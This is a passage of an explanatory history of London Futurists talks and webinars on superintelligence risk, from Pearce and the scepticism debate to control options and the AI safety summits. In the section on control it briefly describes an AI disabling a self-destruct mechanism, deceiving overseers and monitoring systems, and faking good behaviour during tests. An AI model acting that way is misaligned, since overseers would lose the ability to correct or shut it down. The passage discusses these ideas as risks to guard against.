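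Londoners could also hear the book criticised. In a free public lecture for Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) traced the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1965, and argued that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom to revive it. This influence might explain why audiences found the idea so easy to picture, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is right.

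### Pearce's organic singularity

David Pearce, who had founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, imagined a very different kind of superintelligence. He spoke at Birkbeck on 11 May 2013 alongside Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex. London Futurists held the meeting to mark the publication of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays with replies from critics. Eden was its lead editor, and Pearce had contributed two of the articles. The meeting notice included the question "Existential risk or cultist fantasy?" about the Singularity.

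In his talk "An Organic Singularity?", Pearce proposed that humans, whom he called "recursively self-improving organic robots", would edit their own DNA until they became superintelligent. They would use genetic engineering to become more intelligent, then use the extra intelligence to do better genetic engineering, which is the same loop that Bostrom feared in machines.

If Pearce is right, the orthogonality thesis is less worrying, because the superintelligent beings would be descended from humans and might keep human sympathies. But people take about twenty years to grow up, while a program can copy itself in minutes. Bostrom considered genetic enhancement in *Superintelligence*, as Brundage notes, and concluded that machines would have "enormous" advantages, since engineers can copy them, edit them and add memory. Pearce's loop would have to finish before anyone built such a machine,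 or his improved humans would have to stop it from being built. Heavily edited humans might also lose their sympathies, just as Bostrom warned that a copy of a human brain could lose its original values as people enhanced it.

Pearce also used "superintelligence" in a broader sense, which he called "full-spectrum", and he had given a talk on "empathetic superintelligence" at the 2011 conference. In his view, a mind that could plan but could not understand what others feel would lack a large part of intelligence. That may be a better use of the word, but it doesn't remove the danger, because a machine that is good only at planning could do everything Bostrom's argument describes.

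### The webinar on AI risk scepticism

On 27 May 2023 London Futurists held a free webinar on the arguments against worrying about AI. The main guests were Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who had just published a survey of those arguments. Mariana Todorova, a Bulgarian futurist and former member of parliament, joined them. She was on a team studying AGI scenarios for the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists whose UK branch London Futurists hosts. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Assessing AI Risk Skepticism*, Wood moderated the discussion and it was recorded.

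The panel was an odd one for the subject, because Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy both think the sceptics are wrong, and the notice on Meetup did not present any of the speakers as a sceptic. Their survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which rather assumes that the objections are wrong. It distinguishes sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent, from denialists, who dismiss it. In an earlier survey with the same main title, Yampolskiy (2021) compared denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, but conceded that evidence about future superintelligence was weaker, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

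Yampolskiy also suggested that AI researchers have a financial interest in playing down the danger. Many do, but people who work on AI safety have an interest in playing it up, and the 2023 survey suggests considering motives on both sides. Scepticism was once normal among experts. In 2009, the year of Legg's talk, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

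The most familiar objection in the survey is that superintelligence is too far away to matter. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes a reply that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. It adds that making AI safe could take longer than making it powerful. Ng's objection is weaker now, because few people who follow AI would be confident that superintelligence is centuries away.

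Michael Littman, another AI researcher, had a better argument for waiting. He compared designing safeguards for AGI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that researchers had already published a good deal of useful work and that AI was already in use. Littman's point was reasonable in 2015, when safety researchers had little to experiment on. They now have language models, which at least resemble the systems they worry about.

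Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objected that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of events and fails if any link does. The arithmetic supports him, since a chain of five events, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, has only a 33 per cent chance of completion. At 50 per cent each, the chance is about 3 per cent. The 2023 survey answers that AI already causes harm, which is true but doesn't show that any chain leads to extinction. Yampolskiy's earlier paper gives a stronger reply, that there are many routes to disaster, including someone building a dangerous AI on purpose. Breaking one chain leaves the others intact. Even a 3 per cent risk of extinction would be alarming, so Shermer's argument is more a reason to lower the estimate than to stop worrying.

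The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that the story made sense. He thought it required people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that could rewire brains but misunderstood a simple instruction. The survey replies that people might get only one chance to test a superintelligence. Pinker was partly right about instructions, since language models usually understand what people mean, and Armstrong's coffins now seem an unlikely misunderstanding. But a machine can understand what someone wants without having it as a goal, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

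Other sceptics think that bias, surveillance, unemployment or climate change should come first. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody has to choose, and that some safety work helps with both present and future systems. That is true of some research, but less so of politicians' attention or an evening's discussion, where time spent on extinction leaves less for other subjects. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that safe superintelligence could solve the other problems, but this assumes that people can make it safe, which Yampolskiy himself doubts.

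The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts more of Bostrom's case than most critics do. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, he agrees that nobody yet knows how to prevent an unfriendly superintelligence, and that the risk is above zero. But he thinks it is rational to expect a solution, as people do with many unsolved problems, and that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. How rational that expectation is depends on who is working on the problem and how long they have. Engineers solve many problems after a failure shows them what went wrong, but if Bostrom is right about a fast takeoff, they would have to solve this one before any failure.

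## What to do about superintelligence: control, activism and the AI summits

Tony Czarnecki spoke to London Futurists in April 2017 about who could save humanity from superintelligence. Earlier speakers had mostly discussed when such a machine might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Czarnecki is an economist who runs Sustensis, a think tank on how people might live alongside a superintelligence.

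Czarnecki's answer is largely political. The notice for a later event lists four of his books (London Futurists, 2022). The first has the same question in its title. In the others, he proposes that all nations federate and reform democracy at the same time, and says that people need a new system of values, which a superintelligence might inherit.

Czarnecki returned on 30 April 2022 for a webinar that Wood hosted with Rohit Talwar. He thought there was no perfect way to control AI, but one approach might give people enough control "at a price". The Millennium Project's *Artificial Intelligence Control* (2022), which accompanies the recording, gives the webinar's title as "Will 2030 be a tipping point for Artificial Intelligence Control?" If 2030 is the tipping point, the political part of his plan will come too late, since the world's nations could hardly federate in eight years. The part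 about values is more practical, because developers already decide what behaviour to reward when they train a model.

### Yampolskiy on the limits of control

The control problem is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against human interests. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can solve it, gave a London Futurists webinar on the subject on 5 February 2022. The Meetup notice included the question of whether safety methods for "narrow" AI, which is built for a limited range of tasks, would still work on a superintelligence. Two days after the webinar, Wood wrote that Yampolskiy had given several reasons why control would be "deeply difficult", but didn't list them. Yampolskiy returned in 2023 for the webinar on AI risk scepticism.

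Yampolskiy's papers give a good idea of what his arguments were. He had discussed three of the papers the year before in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). One argument is that people might know a superintelligence's goal without being able to predict what it would do to achieve it. Similarly, people can predict that a chess program will win, but to predict its exact moves they would have to play as well as the program does.

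Explanations don't solve this, because a complete account of a very complex system's decision would be too long for anyone to follow, and a shorter one would leave out details that might matter.

The paper on controllability uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. A better car would wait for a safe place, and a cleverer one might guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next services. The cleverest might drive to the gym without being told, because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise. At each step the car becomes more helpful and the passenger has less control over it.

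These arguments are convincing against perfect control but weaker against control that is good enough, since people already rely on many machines and institutions they can't fully predict or understand. Yampolskiy would reply that a mistake by a superintelligence could leave people no chance to recover. So the disagreement is about how much safety margin people need, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

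In another interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, Yampolskiy compared people to squirrels. Squirrels have no idea how people could kill them all, because guns and traps are outside their model of the world. He therefore thinks it unreasonable to ask him exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone. His objection is fair, but it makes his claim very hard to test.

### Nine options

Wood responded to the February webinar by publishing a list of nine options for controlling a superintelligence. He wanted three speakers to defend their preferred options for up to fifteen minutes each, then debate them with one another and the audience. He phrased the options as questions and did not rate them, but each has a fairly clear attraction and problem.

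| Option | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confine it in a box or a simulation | It can do little harm directly, even if its goals are bad | It is useful only if people act on its answers, which lets it influence them |
| Build in a deep respect for humanity | This could keep working after people can no longer supervise it | Nobody knows how to define such respect exactly or check that a machine has it |
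| Give it no agency or ambition | A machine that wants nothing has no reason to resist people | Machines that act are more useful, so somebody will probably build one |
| Make it check its plans with people | People can stop a bad plan before it does any harm | People are slow and may not understand the plan |
| Watch it with narrower AI systems | They can keep up with its speed, and are less dangerous themselves | It may find tricks that a less capable monitor misses |
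| Add a self-destruct mechanism | This offers a last chance if everything else fails | A machine with almost any goal has a reason to disable it |
| Merge people with it | People share in the intelligence and don't fall behind | Brains may improve much more slowly than computers |
| Forbid the research | Nobody has to control a machine that doesn't exist | A ban needs worldwide enforcement and gives up the benefits |
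| Trust it to do the right thing | Nobody has to outwit a superior mind | Intelligence does not guarantee good goals |

Developers could combine several of these methods, but a combination is safer only if the methods fail for different reasons. A machine that could deceive its human overseers might also deceive the monitoring systems.

In 2010 Wood had preferred hybrid intelligence, in which humans merge with AI, to the alternatives. But when a reader later raised Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, Wood replied that he was "unconvinced". By then he thought the limits of the skull and brain would hold people back while AI on silicon improved much faster.

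Wood was also sceptical about banning AGI. In February 2023, he argued that it might emerge from improvements to narrower systems, such as programs for checking facts or recognising emotions, so a ban on deliberate AGI projects might miss it. Many AI researchers believe that their work could cure cancer or make fusion power possible, and he didn't expect them to accept money to stop.

### Successors, activists and optimists

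Other speakers questioned whether people should want to stay in control. Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research company Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, had already taken part in a London Futurists panel on regulating AGI. The Lifeboat Foundation recommended that discussion partly because the other two panellists' opinions differed so much from his.

Faggella returned for a webinar on 17 December 2022, with Talwar and the South African futurist Bronwyn Williams as respondents, according to The Millennium Project's *AGI and the future of ethics* (2022). A question in the Meetup notice was whether AGIs would take better care of people than people take of rodents. The discussion covered five possible outcomes for people: staying much as they are, becoming greatly enhanced, merging with AGI, moving into virtual worlds, or handing over to beings with richer minds than their own.

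Faggella is most interested in the handover from humans to posthuman intelligence. London Futurists later quoted his view that creating such intelligence would be the most morally important event imaginable, and that people should make sure it is "a worthy successor". Bostrom's case against extinction also gives great weight to future minds. But someone who cares only about the quality and number of those minds might accept human extinction if better minds followed.

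It is hard to know whether they would be better. One danger raised at the webinar was that AGIs might not be conscious, so a universe full of them would contain no experience at all. There is no reliable test for machine consciousness. A careless developer could also hand the future to something like Bostrom's AI that counts grains of sand. Faggella therefore also needs a solution to much of the control problem, one that lasts at least long enough to choose the successor.

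Wood's own answer was activism. His February 2023 post opens with a survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 per cent of whom agreed, at least weakly, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is a low bar, but the respondents had published in the field. Wood divided the reactions he had seen into denial, sabotage, trust and "hustle". He preferred hustle, meaning urgent work on AI safety and on ways to monitor AI worldwide without an autocratic world government. He invited readers to join Future Surge, the "activist wing" of London Futurists.

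He described one form of denial in which people reason that preventing an AI catastrophe would require pervasive surveillance and a world dictatorship, which would be terrible, so the risk can't be that bad. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a disease is no less dangerous when its treatment is unpleasant. A better version of the argument would be that the risk is real but the remedy might be worse, and Wood's search for "middle ways" is a reply to that version.

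Wood made the case in person at Birkbeck on 29 April 2023, in "The case for Singularity Activism". The Meetup notice described five responses to that year's new AI systems: dismissing them as hype, speeding up, putting more money into safety research, pausing the largest experiments for six months or enforcing a complete halt. Wood argued for the pause, according to *The AI summer keeps going*, a sympathetic post that reproduced his outline. He thought AGI could be only three to five years away and planned to answer six common criticisms of a pause.

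A pause on the largest experiments is much easier to enforce than a ban on all AI research, because those experiments need huge numbers of specialised chips. But it would not have stopped the smaller improvements that Wood had warned about two months earlier, and the leading laboratories did not pause anyway.

*The AI summer keeps going* set Wood's talk beside an interview with Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who had helped organise staff against the company's military work. Whittaker thought that talk of AI wiping people out distracted from the few corporations that control the technology, and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Her concern about corporate power is compatible with Wood's about safety, since a company under commercial pressure is more likely to cut corners. Her point about unplugging was true of the systems of 2023, but a superintelligence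 might foresee the attempt.

Wood later gave a revised version of another talk on catastrophic AI risk, which he had first presented at a meeting on beneficial general intelligence in Panama City. London Futurists reported that some participants there had called it the best talk of the event, while others thought it "a mistake that so much time was given to this subject".

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the SingularityNET Foundation, represented the trusting response. He has chaired or vice-chaired the international organisation Humanity+ since 2008. London Futurists' *Transhumanism*, the notice for his webinar on 26 April 2025, describes the view in his recent book that a Singularity is very likely and could be inconceivably positive. He expects the transition to go most smoothly if the people who bring it about are compassionate and self-aware.

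Wood had quoted Goertzel at length two years earlier. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky overlooked "currents of love and wisdom" in the world, which people could draw on to create compassionate AGIs. Wood considered the hopeful idea that an AI might discover universal moral principles by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go without human examples. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody has an equivalent way to score morality. Wood noted that even if an AI did find the right principles, it might not follow them.

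Three weeks before the webinar, Wood gave another reason for doubt. He found that people who expected a superintelligence to be wise often assumed it would be a pacifist and never lie. Serious thinkers have disagreed for centuries about just wars and deception, and more recently about nuclear deterrence. An AI that learned ethics from their books could conclude that a first strike was justified. Goertzel is surely right that the developers' character matters, but kind people can build a machine that behaves in ways they didn't intend.

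### The summit talks

Britain announced in 2023 that it would host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *Bletchley Park* (Wood, 2023) lists seven ways the summit could fail. For example, delegates might talk only about existing AI, or compete to say virtuous things about fairness while ignoring threats to millions of lives. Wood also worried that they would believe the technology companies too readily, and wrote that voluntary self-monitoring would not be enough.

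The Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture organised two public events before the summit. The Observatory is a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, and Conjecture is a company that works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AI Summit Talks*, their announcement of the first event, the organisers asked for the best and worst scenarios for humanity. London Futurists described its role as support, and Wood moderated.

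More than 250 people came to Conway Hall on the evening of 10 October. The advertised speakers were Yampolskiy, the Conservative MP Sir Robert Buckland, and Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture. Jaan Tallinn, a panellist at the 2014 discussion of Barrat's book, was on this panel too. The other panellists were Alexandra Mousavizadeh, an economist; Tom Ough, a journalist; and two policy analysts, Eva Behrens and Andrea Miotti.

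The next event was at Wilton Hall, beside Bletchley Park, on the afternoon before the summit. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* offered 260 places, about a hundred more than the summit had for its guests. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the author of *Human Compatible*, was to speak first, with a reply from Leahy. The panel that followed had eight members, including Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, a journalist from *The Economist* and a senior Dutch civil servant. The whole event lasted ninety minutes, so the audience can't have had long for questions. London Futurists advertised a livestream and a gathering in a nearby pub.

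The summit produced a joint declaration, a plan for an international scientific report and further meetings in South Korea and France. The One World Trust, a British charity concerned with global governance, called the results "a major step forward". By Wood's criteria, they were mixed, because China signed the declaration along with the United States, extending the summit's reach beyond the usual allies, but the companies' promises to let governments test their models were voluntary. Officials had presumably agreed on most of the declaration's text before the speeches at Wilton Hall.

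### Eighty-eight questions

The Existential Risk Observatory organised an online event in May 2024, around the time of the South Korean summit, and Wood again moderated. The main speaker was Yoshua Bengio. Brundage had reported Bengio's earlier doubts about rapid progress. Tallinn and Tegmark were on the panel with three journalists and Holly Elmore, who ran the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI.

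People sent in far more questions than Wood had time to ask. *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions* (Wood, 2024) lists all 88, starting with those that got the most votes. Wood warned readers not to take the order too seriously, since people were voting while they listened.

The question with the most votes was about what role the United Nations should play, and three others also mentioned the UN. People wanted to know whether to call for a global moratorium, whether a documentary could do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change, and whether it was more important to inform the public or politicians. Several wanted career advice. Hardly anyone challenged the idea that AI could be catastrophic, although one person, well down the list, asked, "How exactly will AI 'kill' everyone?" The questioners evidently already took the risk seriously, so the list is poor evidence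 of what the wider public thought.

Some of the technical questions were excellent. Bengio had proposed an "AI scientist" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, a version of Wood's option of an AI with no agency. One person asked why the criticisms that Yudkowsky and others had made of "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions, would not apply to it. An oracle can still do harm if people follow its bad advice, or if someone connects it to a program that acts. Another person pointed out that a harmful AI might fake good behaviour during a test, and wondered whether this made most current safety strategies useless.

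Ten of the 88 entries, apparently all by the same person, promoted "symbolic knowledge graphs". The writer wanted people to inspect and approve an AI's plans on a diagram of its concepts, and in one entry called the discussion "really painful to watch".

Some people complained about the event itself. One asked the others to "stop interrupting the only woman on the panel", and another objected to the lack of diversity and suggested it was one cause of the risks from AI. The speakers were indeed mostly men. Elmore was the only woman among the seven, and the two events in 2023 had announced two women each, out of eight and ten speakers. Tallinn was on all three programmes. Two people asked for subtitles, and another thought the detail of Bengio's research was too much for a general audience.

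The harshest comment was that if nobody explained how safety theory would get into AI development, "then you are merely a talking shop". That was a fair challenge to this panel because, although Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, no speaker worked for a company building the most advanced systems. Nobody could say from the inside what such a company would do with the research.

London Futurists held a webinar on 18 January 2025, ahead of the next summit, in Paris that February. Faggella spoke with Jerome Glenn, who directs the Millennium Project, and Patty O'Callaghan, a software specialist. The subjects included how to prevent an arms race and what ordinary citizens could do. Another advertised topic was which "canary signals" of an approaching catastrophe people should agree on in advance, and what they should prepare to do if one appeared. This was perhaps the most useful topic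 of the series, because companies and governments will find it easier to agree on a warning sign before it appears than afterwards, when one of them would lose its lead by stopping.

Faggella thought that all the players are selfish, so discussions of governance should focus on incentives instead of calling some players good and others bad. A draft London Futurists listing for a webinar that October, *Options for the future of global AI governance*, named him again, along with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It is unclear whether the webinar took place.

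### Warnings and coalitions in 2026

By 2026 the group was discussing why warnings about AI so often fail. The Meetup notice for an online swarm gave four reasons: people hate thinking about annihilation, they can't easily picture exponential change, the discussion is often too abstract, and people resent instructions from "self-declared elites" that leave them nothing to contribute.

The guests included Anthony Bailey, who had left an AI job at Amazon to volunteer for PauseAI, and Mayank Adlakha, a policy adviser at ControlAI. Adlakha had worked for the British government, where he helped set up its AI Safety Institute and contributed to the Bletchley summit. He had since briefed more than 80 parliamentarians on AI risk.

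Their organisations work in different ways. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February, and called the march the largest protest yet specifically about AI. ControlAI briefs legislators and wants them to prohibit superintelligence. More than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign.

That March, a trial by the research group Social Change Lab supported the swarm's premise. The group had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction was the least effective subject, scoring 14 out of 100, and argues that campaigners should start with something else. That seems sensible for recruiting the public, though what people say after reading a text may differ from what they later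 do. ControlAI's success with lawmakers suggests that a warning about extinction can still work in a private briefing, where there is time to answer objections.

London Futurists held a conference with the IEET on 19 and 20 September 2026 that made AI one part of a much broader political programme. London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* shows 160 attendees, slightly more than the 140 Hughes reported, perhaps because some people registered but didn't attend. The theme was how to build a "technoprogressive" coalition, one that supports new technology but wants society to guide it and share the benefits.

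Six of the nineteen scheduled talks named AI in their titles. Mark Robinson of the Oxford Martin School was to speak on a future international AI agency, and Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, on the race between AI companies. Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK had half an hour to explain how she went from wanting to do blue-sky research to campaigning against extinction. Other scheduled talks covered democracy, ageing and the failings of economics, and the journalist Paul Mason was to speak on post-capitalism and AI agents. Czarnecki had fifteen minutes to speak on trust and democracy in the wake of AI. No later London Futurists event on AI was known by early December.
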